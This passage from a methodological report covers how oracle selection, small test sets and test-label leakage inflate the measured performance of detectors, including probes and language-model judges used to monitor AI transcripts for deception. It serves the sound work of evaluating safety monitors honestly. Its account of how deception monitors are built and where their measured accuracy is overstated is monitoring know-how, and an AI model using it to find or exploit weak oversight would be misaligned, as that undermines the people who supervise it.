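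The formula doesn't require separate estimates of s and r. The standard error of the difference between two detectors' AUCs on the same examples is s√(2(1−r)), so dividing it by √2 gives the factor s√(1−r).

### What small test sets do to AUC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, gave radiologists a formula for s. With n_b bad and n_g good examples, it is

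s² = [θ(1−θ) + (n_b−1)(Q₁−θ²) + (n_g−1)(Q₂−θ²)] / (n_b · n_g)

Q₁ is the probability that two random bad examples both score higher than one random good example. Q₂ is the probability that one random bad example scores higher than two random good ones. A researcher can estimate both by counting in the data or use the approximations Q₁ = θ/(2−θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1+θ), which assume exponential score distributions. Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions gave nearly the same standard error.

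At a true AUC of 0.7, Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576. With 27 examples of each kind, s² is (0.21 + 26 × 0.0485 + 26 × 0.0865) / 729, so s is about 0.071. The table shows how much an oracle choosing among 16 equally good detectors would then gain by chance alone.

| Bad examples | Good examples | s | Chance gain at r = 0.5 | Chance gain at r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 27 | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.049 |
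| 22 | 878 | 0.063 | 0.079 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.013 |

The second row has almost 17 times as many examples as the first, but its scores are nearly as noisy because the smaller class limits their precision. Adding good transcripts to a test with 22 bad ones therefore reduces the noise only slightly.

These figures are illustrative and do not correct any published result. The first two rows use the numbers of examples in two datasets from Natarajan and colleagues, but the probes in that work are not equally good, and the correlation between their errors is unknown. Chance effects of this size could not explain the largest gain they report, 0.323 on a dataset with more than 200 responses, where s is about 0.036.

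The correlation matters as much as the number of examples. Hanley and McNeil's sequel, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), has a table that converts the correlation between two sets of ratings into the correlation between their AUCs. Probes with the same design and similar training data will tend to have a high r, so adding a near-duplicate to the candidates hardly increases the chance gain. A mixture of probes and language-model judges probably has a lower r, which allows a larger chance gain.

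A high r also makes real differences easier to find. In Hanley and McNeil's sample-size calculations, an 80% chance of distinguishing an AUC of 0.70 from one of 0.75 requires 652 bad and 652 good examples for each detector, if the two detectors score separate examples. If both score the same examples and r is 0.85, roughly 100 of each should be enough, because the variance of the difference is multiplied by 1 − r.

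Adding scenarios does not shrink the false gain. Each scenario contributes its own positive amount, so an average over 100 scenarios has the same expected bias as an average over ten, but its smaller error bar is more misleading. *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (2026) reports this pattern for a related problem, deciding how many attempts a solver should make on each instance. In simulations where all instances were alike, the false gain stayed flat as the number of instances grew, and more samples per instance did not reduce it either. For detectors, more examples per scenario do reduce the false gain, since quadrupling them halves s.

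### When some detectors really are better

The formula assumes that the detectors are equally good, which is the worst case. Decision analysts call the general problem the optimizer's curse, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced in 2006. They measure it by expected disappointment, the average amount by which the chosen option's estimated value exceeds its true value. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give the following values for three options whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.

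| Spacing between true values | Expected disappointment | Probability of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for a spacing of 1 and 0.05 for a spacing of 2 because of an error in the simulation. The curse therefore persists at larger differences than those figures suggest. For detectors tested on 100 bad and 100 good examples with r = 0.5, one unit in this table corresponds to an AUC difference of 0.026. If three detectors had true AUCs 0.026 apart, the measured AUC of the one that scored best would still exceed its true AUC by about 0.014 on average.

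Disappointment has two sources. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true best value by about 0.23 on average, which inflates the oracle's score. The other 0.31 is the average real loss, to anyone who chooses using the same results, from sometimes picking a worse option.

Chance inflates the highest measured AUC most when the detectors are equally good. If detector k has true AUC θ_k and measurement error e_k, the highest measured AUC is at most the highest θ_k plus the highest e_k. On average, it therefore exceeds the highest true AUC by at most the expected largest error, which is the chance gain among equal detectors with the same noise. The average overstatement also cannot be negative, because the truly best detector is always available and its measured AUC is correct on average.

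### Detectors that change their minds

The noise from a language-model judge that samples its output would remain even with an unlimited test set.

Cameron and colleagues, whose portfolio of identical solvers appeared earlier, studied only this kind of noise. Suppose a randomised solver's running time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 700 seconds. The fastest of n independent copies then takes 700/n seconds on average, so an oracle with ten copies seems to need only 70 seconds. They also note that one randomised solver is enough to bias the oracle if the portfolio contains any other solver.

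Their test with real solvers used 21 randomised solvers and 50 random logical formulas. The bias grew with the number of solvers and shrank as the researchers averaged over more runs. There was little scope for bias on formulas from practical applications, where randomised solvers supplied only 4% of the oracle's winners, compared with 81% on random formulas. Similarly, a comparison of language-model judges may have a lot of run-to-run noise, while a comparison of probes has none.

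### An oracle that counts any success

Random outputs cause a second problem when the oracle chooses separately for each transcript. Suppose judge m classifies transcript i correctly with probability p_im each time it runs. Someone who commits to one judge for that transcript will be right with a probability of at most

R_i = max_m p_im

Many published oracles instead count a success if any recorded output was right. If the runs are independent, the probability of that is

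U_i = 1 − (1 − p_i1)(1 − p_i2) … (1 − p_iM)

With ten judges that are each independently right 10% of the time, R_i is 0.10 and U_i is 0.651. The difference of 0.551 comes from having ten attempts and knowing afterwards which one worked, so more data would not remove it. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, by Teng-Ruei Chen, calls this difference the premium. It also proves that U_i can lie anywhere between R_i and the smaller of 1 and the sum of the p_im, depending on how much the judges' successes overlap.

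A deployer could run all ten judges and raise an alarm whenever any of them flags a transcript. This would catch 65% of bad transcripts of this kind, but it would also raise more false alarms. Ten judges that each independently flag 1% of good transcripts would together flag 9.6%. The oracle avoids these extra false alarms only because it uses the true labels.

With 30 responses per model, Chen's premium was 0.37 percentage points on GSM8K (school mathematics), 3.54 on MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and 5.10 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). The GSM8K premium came entirely from 13 of the 500 questions, where it averaged 14 points.

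On 100 held-out MATH-500 problems, the model that had done best on the training problems got 80.0%. Knowing the best model for each problem would have given 85.0%, and the usual oracle, which counts any correct answer, got 88.3%. A method that commits to one model per problem therefore could not have gained 3.3 of the 8.2 points between the fixed model and the usual oracle. A simple trained selector got 79.7%, slightly less than the fixed model. The 85.0% is somewhat too high, because the same 30 responses were used both to pick the best model for each problem and to score it.

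The premium cannot be detected with a single response per model, because every estimated p_im is then 0 or 1, which makes R_i and U_i equal by construction. With only a few responses, noise inflates the estimate of R_i, so much of the premium looks like a real benefit of choosing the right model. On MATH-500, the estimated premium was 2.37 points with five responses, 3.02 with ten and 3.54 with 30.

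*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) found a smaller premium of 0.59 points among three stronger models on the same 500 problems. An oracle based on one response per model could score from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which of the 30 responses was kept. That 1.2-point range is about as wide as the estimated 1.27 points that a perfect choice of model would add to the best single model. Running the smallest reasoning model three times and counting a problem as solved if any answer was correct gave 97.99%, the same as running all three models once each. Most of what looked like complementary strengths could therefore have come from retries. Researchers comparing detectors could run the same control by computing the oracle gain among several runs of one judge.

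This problem is much smaller when an oracle picks one detector for a whole scenario. The AUC averages over many transcripts before the oracle picks, so most of the luck in individual outputs cancels, and the rest adds to s.

*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) estimated both effects for 21 language models on 16 benchmarks, using ten answers from each model to every question. Its accuracy figures, in percent, vary with the choice of oracle. BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, had the largest bias.

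| Choice | Mean of 16 benchmarks | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4 | 35.8 |
| Best model for each question, after correction | 88.8 | 49.1 |
| Best model for each question, uncorrected | 89.4 | 53.6 |
| Any correct answer, one per model | 91.7 | 66.7 |

An oracle that counts any correct answer gives an apparent gain of 30.9 points on BigCodeBench, of which 13.3 remain for someone who commits to one model. On average over the benchmarks, 6.4 of 9.3 points remain. The paper's headline result, an 82% reduction in errors, assumes ten answers from every model and a perfect judge that costs nothing. Committing to the best model for each question cuts errors by 54%.

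### Splitting each scenario in half

The simplest way to remove the winner's curse is to choose on one set of examples and score on another. For each scenario, a researcher would:

1. Divide the bad examples at random into halves A and B, and do the same with the good examples.
2. Find the detector with the highest AUC on half A.
3. Record that detector's AUC on half B, together with the default's AUC on half B.
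4. Average the difference over all scenarios.

The winner was chosen using only half A, so errors in half B are as likely to lower the winner's AUC as to raise it. With 16 detectors that all have a true AUC of 0.7, 13 bad and 13 good examples per half, and r = 0.5, the winner would appear to be 0.13 above the default on half A, but its expected advantage on half B is zero. The split-half check by Natarajan and colleagues differs in step 3, where they recorded ranks instead of AUCs.

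*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) applies a similar check to small language models that answer a question N times and take a majority vote. An oracle that picked the best N for each problem seemed to add 14 points for a Qwen model and 17 for a Llama model. Choosing N on half of the 64 stored answers and scoring it on the other half, over 500 random splits, lowered the oracle's score by 2.2 and 2.6 points, respectively. The check could not include N = 64 because each half held only 32 answers. In a separate estimate that covered the largest available N, the overstatement was 4 to 5 points.

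Splitting tends to underestimate the true oracle gain, because choosing with half of the examples leads to more mistakes than choosing with all of them. The estimate is also imprecise. With 13 examples of each kind in half B and r = 0.5, the standard error of the winner's advantage is about 0.10 for one scenario and about 0.03 for an average over ten independent scenarios.

Random halves are also more similar to each other than to the data in the next deployment. If a dataset contains five versions of the same prompt, some will land in A and some in B, and a detector that happens to suit that prompt will do well on both. Keeping all versions of a prompt in the same half avoids this.

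### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting uses every example for both choosing and scoring, but never scores a choice on the examples used to make it. In the simplest version, the researcher also chooses on B and scores on A, then averages the two results. With five parts, or folds, the researcher chooses on four and scores on the fifth, repeating this until every fold has been used for scoring. Each choice then uses 80% of the examples instead of 50%, so it is closer to the choice the researcher would make using the full dataset.

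The researcher may pick different detectors in different folds, and their suspicion scores may be on different scales. A score of 8 from a language-model judge cannot be compared with a score of 0.9 from a probe, so the researcher should compute an AUC within each fold and average the results. Each fold therefore needs enough examples of both classes. With 22 lies, each of ten folds would have only two or three, and each of five folds would have four or five.

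The result applies to the method of choosing a detector, not to any particular detector. If the method picks four different detectors across the five folds, the average over the folds is a fair estimate of what the method achieves, but it doesn't identify which detector to install. Such disagreement suggests that several detectors perform about equally well or that the data are too noisy to separate them.

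Many researchers repeat the procedure over hundreds of random splits. This removes the effect of chance in how the examples were split, but not in which examples were sampled, since every split uses the same ones. The spread of results over 500 splits is therefore not a confidence interval.

### Running each detector again

For detectors with random outputs, a second run serves as the second half. The researcher picks the winner using some of the runs and scores it on others.

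*How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) shows how much of an oracle gain can be chance in models that control robots. The oracle picks the best of several candidate actions after seeing how each one turned out. With one recorded outcome per candidate, it seemed to raise the success rate by 0.102. When the choice used three outcomes per candidate and the score came from a fresh one, the gain was 0.009, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.023. In three other models the candidates were nearly identical, and the robot's final hand positions differed by a median of only 0.07 to 0.18 cm. The usual oracle still showed gains of 7.9, 4.3 and 6.4 percentage points, of which 9% to 18% remained on fresh outcomes. These candidates are similar to the identical solvers of Cameron and colleagues.

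Scoring on fresh runs matters even when there are many runs. Cameron and colleagues used the same 50 runs to pick the best solver and to estimate its performance, which leaves a small bias that disappears only as the number of runs grows.

Repeating runs on the same transcripts does not measure the noise that comes from a small test set. If a judge's AUC has a total standard error of 0.071 and varies by 0.03 between runs, differences between runs account for only 18% of the total variance. For a linear probe they account for none of it, so a researcher who relied on repeated runs would wrongly conclude that none of the oracle gain was chance. A comparison that includes detectors whose scores vary between runs should therefore use one half of the transcripts and one set of runs to choose the detector, and the other half and different runs to score it.

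Fowler and colleagues used repeated answers differently, to estimate what the oracle would be with unlimited answers. In theory, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√G, where G is the number of answers, so one can compute the oracle for several values of G, fit the curve α + β · G^(−λ) and take α as the corrected oracle. In simulations, λ ranged from 0.25 to 0.75, and the curve fitted well only with about 50 answers or more. They had ten, so they used a more flexible curve with five unknowns. They compared it with a second correction, which models each question's difficulty and topic and each model's aptitude for the topic. Both corrections depend on assumptions that ten answers can hardly test, although the researchers checked the corrections on simulated data where the truth was known.

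The same extrapolation could work for probes, with the number of test examples, n, in place of G. The researcher would compute the oracle gain on random subsets containing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each scenario, plot it against 1/√n and extend the line to 1/√n = 0. This estimate tends to fall below the true value, because the bias shrinks faster than 1/√n once the test is large enough to identify the best detector.

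### Simulating detectors that are all equal

The last procedure estimates how large an oracle gain the same test would produce if no detector were better than any other. The formula with E_K gives a quick answer, but a simulation can use the actual test sets, including their unequal noise and correlations:

1. Draw a new set of bad examples and a new set of good examples from the scenario, at random with replacement. Keep the scores that all detectors gave to an example together.
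2. Compute each detector's AUC on the new set and subtract the AUC it had on the original data. What remains is a simulated error.
3. Subtract the default's error from the largest error among the candidates.
4. Repeat this for every scenario and average the results to get one simulated oracle gain.
5. Do all of this several thousand times.

The average is the chance gain for this set of detectors and scenarios. The spread shows how often chance alone would reach the gain the researcher measured. If a dataset contains groups of related transcripts, step 1 has to draw whole groups. Otherwise the simulation treats near-copies as independent evidence and underestimates the chance gain.

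Subtracting this average from the measured gain usually corrects too much, because real detectors differ and the chance gain is largest when they do not. The simulation also exaggerates chance in easy scenarios, because AUC cannot exceed 1 and a nearly perfect detector therefore cannot have errors as large as a weak detector's. Nor can it reveal faults that affect the labels, since every simulated set inherits them.

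The simulation is still useful for setting the lower end of a range. Suppose an oracle gains 0.11 over the default and the simulation gives a gain of 0.05 from chance. Apart from sampling error, the true oracle gain is between 0.06 and 0.11. If cross-fitting on the same data gives 0.08, the lower end rises to 0.08, because choosing with limited data cannot on average beat choosing with perfect knowledge. At most 0.03 of the 0.11 would then be chance.

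The chance gain measured in one study does not carry over to another. In *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain*, it differed by a factor of two between solvers under the same conditions. Anyone who reports an oracle gain already has the scores needed to simulate the chance gain, and can publish both without rerunning any detector.

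## Choosing with labelled examples from the scenario

A deployer sometimes has labelled examples of the behaviour a monitor needs to catch, such as transcripts from a past incident or a staged test. The deployer can then pick whichever candidate detector has the highest AUC on those examples. This is the most favourable case for a priori selection, but it rarely recovers the whole oracle gain, because the sample is limited and may lack the kinds of bad behaviour that appear later.

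### Training, selection and test examples

A deployer can use labelled examples to train detectors, to choose among them, or to measure the one that won. Each purpose needs its own examples:

1. Set aside a test part before looking at any scores.
2. Train each candidate on the training part. Ready-made detectors skip this step, which leaves more examples for the other parts.
3. Compute each candidate's AUC on the selection part and pick the highest.
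4. Compute the AUCs of the pick and of the default detector on the test part, and report the difference.

The winner's curse biases the winning AUC from step 3 upward. The standard references are Varma and Simon's *Bias in Error Estimation When Using Cross-Validation for Model Selection* (2006) and a 2010 paper by Cawley and Talbot. Cross-validation, which trains on most of the examples, scores on the rest and repeats with a different part held out, does not solve the problem by itself. It gives a fair AUC for one detector fixed beforehand, but the highest of 50 cross-validated AUCs is still biased upward because noise affects which detector scores highest.

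The effect can be large even when the labels mean nothing. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, studied detectors that look for unusual graphs, such as molecules with an abnormal structure. Training such a detector produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies saved along the way. Lu and Yan shuffled the test labels 200 times, so that no checkpoint could really be better than another, and each time took the checkpoint with the highest AUC. On average it beat the final checkpoint by 0.038. With the real labels, the best checkpoint beat the final one by 0.053. (The shuffled search covered the whole training run and the real one could stop early, so 0.038 is an upper limit on what chance could have added.)

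The test part also loses its value if the deployer looks at the result and then picks another detector, a problem covered in a later section.

### Nested cross-validation

With 60 bad examples, three separate parts would hold about 20 each, too few for any of the three purposes. Nested cross-validation lets every example serve all three, at different times:

1. Divide the examples into five outer folds, keeping related examples together.
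2. Set one outer fold aside and divide the rest into five inner folds.
3. Train each candidate on four inner folds, compute its AUC on the fifth, rotate, and average.
4. Take the candidate with the highest inner average, retrain it on all the inner folds, and compute its AUC on the outer fold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each outer fold and average the five outer AUCs.

Only the average from step 5 is fit to report, because each outer fold scores a choice made without it. Ready-made detectors need no training and therefore no inner folds, so cross-fitting, the simpler version described earlier, is enough for them.

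The deployer gets the detector to install by running step 3 once more on all the examples. As with cross-fitting, the average from step 5 describes the procedure, not that particular detector. It usually understates performance slightly, because each outer round ran step 3 on only 80% of the examples.

The number of training runs grows quickly. Five kinds of probe with ten settings each make 50 candidates. Training each candidate in 25 inner rounds takes 1,250 runs, and step 4 adds five more. This is practical for small probes, but not for language models that each need fine-tuning.

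### Testing whether a new detector adds anything

A researcher can use the same procedure to test whether a new detector improves on existing ones. Oracle selection is unsuitable for this test because adding a candidate never lowers the maximum score. When the choice is made on labelled examples, a new detector can make the result worse by scoring highest on those examples and poorly on the test examples.

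In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on 113 datasets. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given text. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, which might help a probe learn from scarce or messy data. Kantamneni and colleagues built their sparse-autoencoder probes by fitting a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes.

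The existing detectors were five kinds of classifier trained on ordinary activations: logistic regression with and without compressing the activations first, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The datasets pose yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. A few concern toxic or hateful language, but none concerns deception. For each dataset, the researchers picked the method with the highest validation AUC and recorded its AUC on a test set of at least 100 examples (1,945 on average). They did this once with the sparse-autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without.

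With up to 1,024 training examples on Gemma 2 9B, the rule chose a sparse-autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. On Llama 3.1 8B, these probes also gave no significant improvement.

Kantamneni and colleagues used test results to decide which autoencoders and how many features to use, and they resolved ties in favour of the new probes. Both choices helped the new probes, which makes the negative result more convincing. Testing several versions at once worked against the new probes, because one version was more likely to get a lucky validation score. But the new probes also did worse in a direct comparison of test AUCs, so the selection rule was not the cause.

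The researchers expected the features to help more under difficult conditions. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The rule now chose the new probes on up to 40 datasets, but there was still no meaningful gain.

Many of those choices are weak evidence of quality. With very few examples, most methods had a perfect validation AUC, and a sparse-autoencoder probe was chosen from those that tied. The researchers used six-fold cross-validation for 13 to 128 examples and left out two at a time for 4 to 12. With three or fewer, they had to choose by performance on the training examples. If a deployer has only a handful of transcripts, several detectors may likewise separate them perfectly, and the choice among those detectors is then arbitrary.

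### Why wins on single datasets vanished

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes on one dataset, about biological weapons. In the larger comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, such probes beat ordinary ones on only 2.2% of datasets. The biological weapons dataset may be one of these exceptions, but Kantamneni and colleagues could not check because they had no access to it.

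This win rate also suggests that most of the 14 selections were mistakes. If it holds for all 113 datasets, the new probes were really better on two or three of them.

A weak baseline is the other likely explanation. Bricken and colleagues summarised each text by each feature's highest value on any token, and did the same with the raw activations. A high feature value can mean that the feature's concept occurs somewhere in the text, but a single dimension of the raw activations usually has no such meaning, so taking its maximum discards information.

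Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the effect. When their new probes could use the maximum over all tokens and the ordinary probes saw only the last token, the new probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The researchers then added an ordinary probe that learns how much weight to give each token, and used validation AUC to choose between versions of both kinds of probe. The win rate dropped to 8.7%. (These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, though the paper gives the number of datasets as 60.) More than half of the apparent wins therefore came from letting only the new probes use all the tokens.

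The dispute is not entirely settled. A 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues found that sparse-autoencoder probes using every feature and several tokens performed best on safety-related datasets, but it compared them only with single-token probes.

### When the selection examples are misleading

Kantamneni and colleagues dropped their selection rule in two experiments because it depends on the validation examples resembling the test examples. When they flipped up to half of the training labels at random, the validation labels were wrong too. They argued that a practitioner would then fall back on whatever had worked best elsewhere. They therefore compared logistic regression with one sparse-autoencoder probe fixed in advance, and logistic regression did better on average.

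Random errors alone would not have made selection impossible, however. Suppose that the classes are equally large and that a share f of the labels is wrong, regardless of how any detector scores the examples. A detector with true AUC θ then has an expected measured AUC of

0.5 + (1 − 2f) × (θ − 0.5)

Random labelling errors move every detector's measured performance towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the detectors' expected order stays the same. But with 20% of the labels wrong, a true difference of 0.05 shrinks to 0.03, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many examples. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a language model labels the transcripts, a detector based on a similar model may make the same mistakes and look better than it is.

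In the other experiment, the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. For example, the researchers translated some into another language or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression again did better on most of the eight datasets. A single autoencoder feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, so it would have ranked near the top on an English validation set. That ranking would have been misleading, because its AUC was 0.64 on French translations. The feature responded to the English words and not to their meaning.

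A deployer is in a similar position if they collect examples of one kind of deception and later encounter another. Research on fraud detection is a close parallel.

### Picking the best epoch after seeing the test results

*The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) compares three detectors that look for anomalous nodes in a network, such as fraudulent accounts. Each detector learns from labelled anomalies of one class and must also find anomalies of unlabelled classes. Papers in this field usually report the AUC at the epoch, or training pass, that did best on the test set, which is oracle selection applied to epochs instead of detectors.

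The researchers ran DEMO, NSReg and their own detector, OUTPOST, with the same data splits and ten random seeds. They scored every run twice, once at the epoch with the best test AUC and once at the epoch with the best validation AUC. The validation set held 30 anomalies of the labelled class and 1% of the normal nodes. Three of the seven networks on which all the detectors could run gave these mean test AUCs:

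| Network | Epoch chosen on | DEMO | NSReg | OUTPOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | test set | 0.778 | 0.837 | 0.851 |
| Computers | validation set | 0.727 | 0.785 | 0.771 |
| Photo | test set | 0.888 | 0.876 | 0.870 |
| Photo | validation set | 0.774 | 0.793 | 0.791 |
| Yelp | test set | 0.731 | 0.739 | 0.745 |
| Yelp | validation set | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.743 |

On Computers, OUTPOST leads NSReg by 0.014 under the oracle rule, a statistically significant difference. Under the validation rule, OUTPOST trails by 0.014, which is not significant, so there is no longer evidence that OUTPOST is better, but the results do not establish that NSReg is better either. Over the seven networks, NSReg leads on three under the oracle rule and on five under the validation rule.

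For OUTPOST, the oracle's advantage was 0.045 to 0.080 on three small networks, including Computers and Photo, where the "anomalies" are relabelled rare classes, but only 0.002 to 0.014 on the three networks with real fraud. Hossain and colleagues attribute the difference to where the anomalies came from, but note that three fraud networks are too few to rule out other causes. Another possible cause is that the fraud networks contain no unlabelled class, so their validation anomalies are of the same kind as their test anomalies. In support of this explanation, the oracle's advantage on Photo grew to 0.178 when the researchers counted only the unlabelled classes. If it is right, labelled examples of one kind of lie would be a poor guide to choosing a deception detector for other kinds.

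Lu and Yan found a similar problem in detectors that score whole graphs and are trained only on normal ones. They tested 21 detectors, 12 of them from the UB-GOLD benchmark, on nine datasets. The benchmark's code used the test set as its validation set, so it saved the checkpoint with the highest test AUC. For those 12 detectors, using that checkpoint instead of the final one raised the mean AUC by 0.051 (95% interval 0.040 to 0.062).

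GLADPro, a newer detector, had the largest drop. Its mean AUC was 0.649 with the best test checkpoint and 0.463 with a checkpoint chosen on held-out normal graphs. On AIDS, a dataset of molecules, GLADPro's own code picks the first epoch, with an AUC of 0.553, because further training only lowers the AUC, which ends at 0.335. The published rule therefore reports the performance of an almost untrained model. Lu and Yan could not firmly confirm that their version of GLADPro reproduces the original, but both means come from the same training runs.

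They also measured how much of the gain survives when someone has labels but must choose honestly. They used half of each test set to pick a checkpoint and the other half to score it, over 200 random splits on eight datasets. On the scoring half:

| Choice of checkpoint | Mean AUC | Gain over final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | 0.616 | – |
| Best on the other half | 0.645 | 0.029 |
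| Best on the scoring half itself | 0.681 | 0.065 |

With the final checkpoint as the default, the surviving share is 44%. This share is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the gain of 0.029 runs from 0.009 to 0.049. It also varies between detectors. InfoGraph-IF kept 0.084 of its oracle gain of 0.115. For SIGNET, one of the strongest detectors, choosing with labels gave an AUC 0.015 lower than keeping the final checkpoint, though the interval includes zero. Some of the halves had as few as ten anomalies, and larger ones would probably preserve more of the gain.

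Another check by Lu and Yan suggests why InfoGraph-IF benefited. They took the best epoch from one training run and used it in another run with a different random seed. On average across the 12 detectors, about half of the gain carried over. For InfoGraph-IF, 0.072 of the 0.101 gain carried over, so stopping early does help that detector. None of SIGNET's gain carried over.

Researchers have known about this practice for years. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark for models that must work on types of data absent from their training. DomainBed treats the selection rule as part of the method under test and reports results for models chosen on the test domain separately, as an oracle. Musgrave and colleagues (2021) and Ericsson and colleagues (2023) later audited work on the related problem of adapting a model to unlabelled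 data. According to Lu and Yan, these audits documented researchers choosing checkpoints with labels they were not supposed to have, and found that performance dropped under realistic validation. The practice has persisted. Of 14 other code bases that Lu and Yan inspected, eight used test labels to choose checkpoints or settings.

### How many bad examples it takes to separate two detectors

Suppose that two detectors have true AUCs 0.05 apart. The number of bad examples needed to tell which is better, with equally many good ones, follows from Hanley and McNeil's variance formula:

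n = [1.645 · √(2V₁(1−r)) + 0.84 · √(V₁ + V₂ − 2r√(V₁V₂))]² / 0.05²

V₁ is for the worse detector and V₂ is for the better one. Each equals Q₁ + Q₂ − 2θ², with Q₁ and Q₂ as defined earlier, and, divided by n, is approximately the variance of that detector's AUC. Here r is the correlation between the errors of the two AUCs. The factor 1.645 limits the risk of declaring a winner between equal detectors to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

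For AUCs of 0.70 and 0.75, V₁ is 0.135 and V₂ is 0.118. If r is zero, the bracket is 1.645 × 0.519 + 0.84 × 0.503 = 1.277. Its square divided by 0.0025 is 652, the figure quoted earlier.

| True AUCs | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.75 | 652 | 326 | 98 |
| 0.80 and 0.85 | 464 | 233 | 71 |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 229 | 116 | 38 |

These numbers assume that the researcher has said beforehand which detector should do better. If either detector could turn out better, the researcher needs about 830 examples instead of 652. Comparing more than two detectors requires still more.

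Even an unlimited supply of good transcripts would lower the first row of the table only to 422, 211 and 63.

Datasets for deception are often much smaller than this. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested probes on AI Liar, which has 27 examples of each kind. Because that is so few, they added a role-playing dataset with 371 of each. By the same formula, 371 of each are enough to separate 0.70 from 0.75 if r is at least about 0.43. This is only a guide, because the calculation treats all examples as independent, while both datasets consist of pairs that share a scenario.

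Making a good choice takes fewer examples than proving that it was good. If a deployer simply picks whichever of two detectors scores higher, and their true AUCs are 0.70 and 0.75, the better one wins this often:

| Examples of each kind | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 70% | 76% | 91% |
| 100 | 84% | 92% | 99% |
| 371 | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

Even 27 examples of each kind are therefore useful. At r = 0.5 the deployer picks the worse detector 24% of the time and so loses 0.012 in AUC on average, compared with 0.025 for a coin toss. But if someone has 200 bad and 200 good examples and uses half for choosing and half for testing, they cannot expect to confirm the gain in that one scenario. The standard error of the difference on the test half would be about 0.036, not much less than the difference. To confirm the gain, they would need more examples or an average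 over many scenarios.

A deployer may also want to avoid replacing a detector's default settings with an alternative that is no better. Hossain and colleagues had planned to keep each detector's defaults unless an alternative's validation AUC, averaged over three seeds, was more than 0.002 higher. The standard error of this difference was 0.004 to 0.008, so noise alone could easily produce a lead that large. Four alternatives met the threshold. The researchers retested three of them with ten seeds, and only one kept its advantage. On a network of Amazon data, the settings chosen for OUTPOST had led the default by 0.0057 in validation, but in the retest they scored 0.004 lower than the default on the test set.

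Hossain and colleagues recommend setting the margin by the standard error of the lead. With 100 examples of each kind, AUCs near 0.7 and r = 0.5, a margin of one standard error would keep the default unless another detector leads by about 0.036. In their study, this margin would have prevented all four switches, including the one that held up, which improved NSReg's AUC by 0.0054.

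## Choosing for a scenario without labels

A deployer often has no labelled examples of the behaviour a monitor needs to catch, perhaps because nobody has seen it happen yet. A selection rule must then rely on other information. Internal scores rate each candidate detector by its output on unlabelled data from the new scenario. Meta-learning uses labelled results from past scenarios to predict which detector will do well in the new one. Matching by description uses knowledge of the threat and of how each detector works.

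Most of the evidence comes from anomaly detection, the search for unusual data points such as fraudulent payments. Detectors in that field usually work without labels, so its researchers faced the problem of choosing one without labels early. Detecting deception differs somewhat, because a deceptive transcript need not look unusual.

Many of these studies report average precision instead of AUC. For each bad example, one computes the share of bad examples among all those that score at least as high. Average precision is the mean of these shares. Random scoring gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of bad examples in the data, but an AUC of 0.5, so a gain of 0.05 in one metric is not comparable with a gain of 0.05 in the other.

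### Internal scores

*A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested seven internal strategies on 39 datasets. Each strategy scored 297 models and picked the one with the highest score. A model here is one of eight detection algorithms with particular settings.

Some strategies evaluate each model by itself. The Xie–Beni index splits a model's suspicion scores into a high group and a low group, then measures how compact and far apart the groups are. A detector that gave every point a 0 or a 1 at random would therefore be rated excellent by this index. A strategy called IREOS also uses the data, and tests how easily a classifier can separate the points that the model scores as suspicious from the rest. It took more than 16 days on the largest dataset.

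Other strategies measure agreement between models. ModelCentrality gives model i the score

MC_i = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ B_ij, summed over all other models j

where N is the number of models and B_ij is the similarity between the rankings that models i and j give to the data points. The strategy therefore picks the model closest to the consensus.

| Choice | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Random model | 0.342 |
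| IREOS | 0.335 |
| Xie–Beni index | 0.354 |
| Isolation forest with random settings | 0.399 |
| ModelCentrality, best of three versions | 0.404 |

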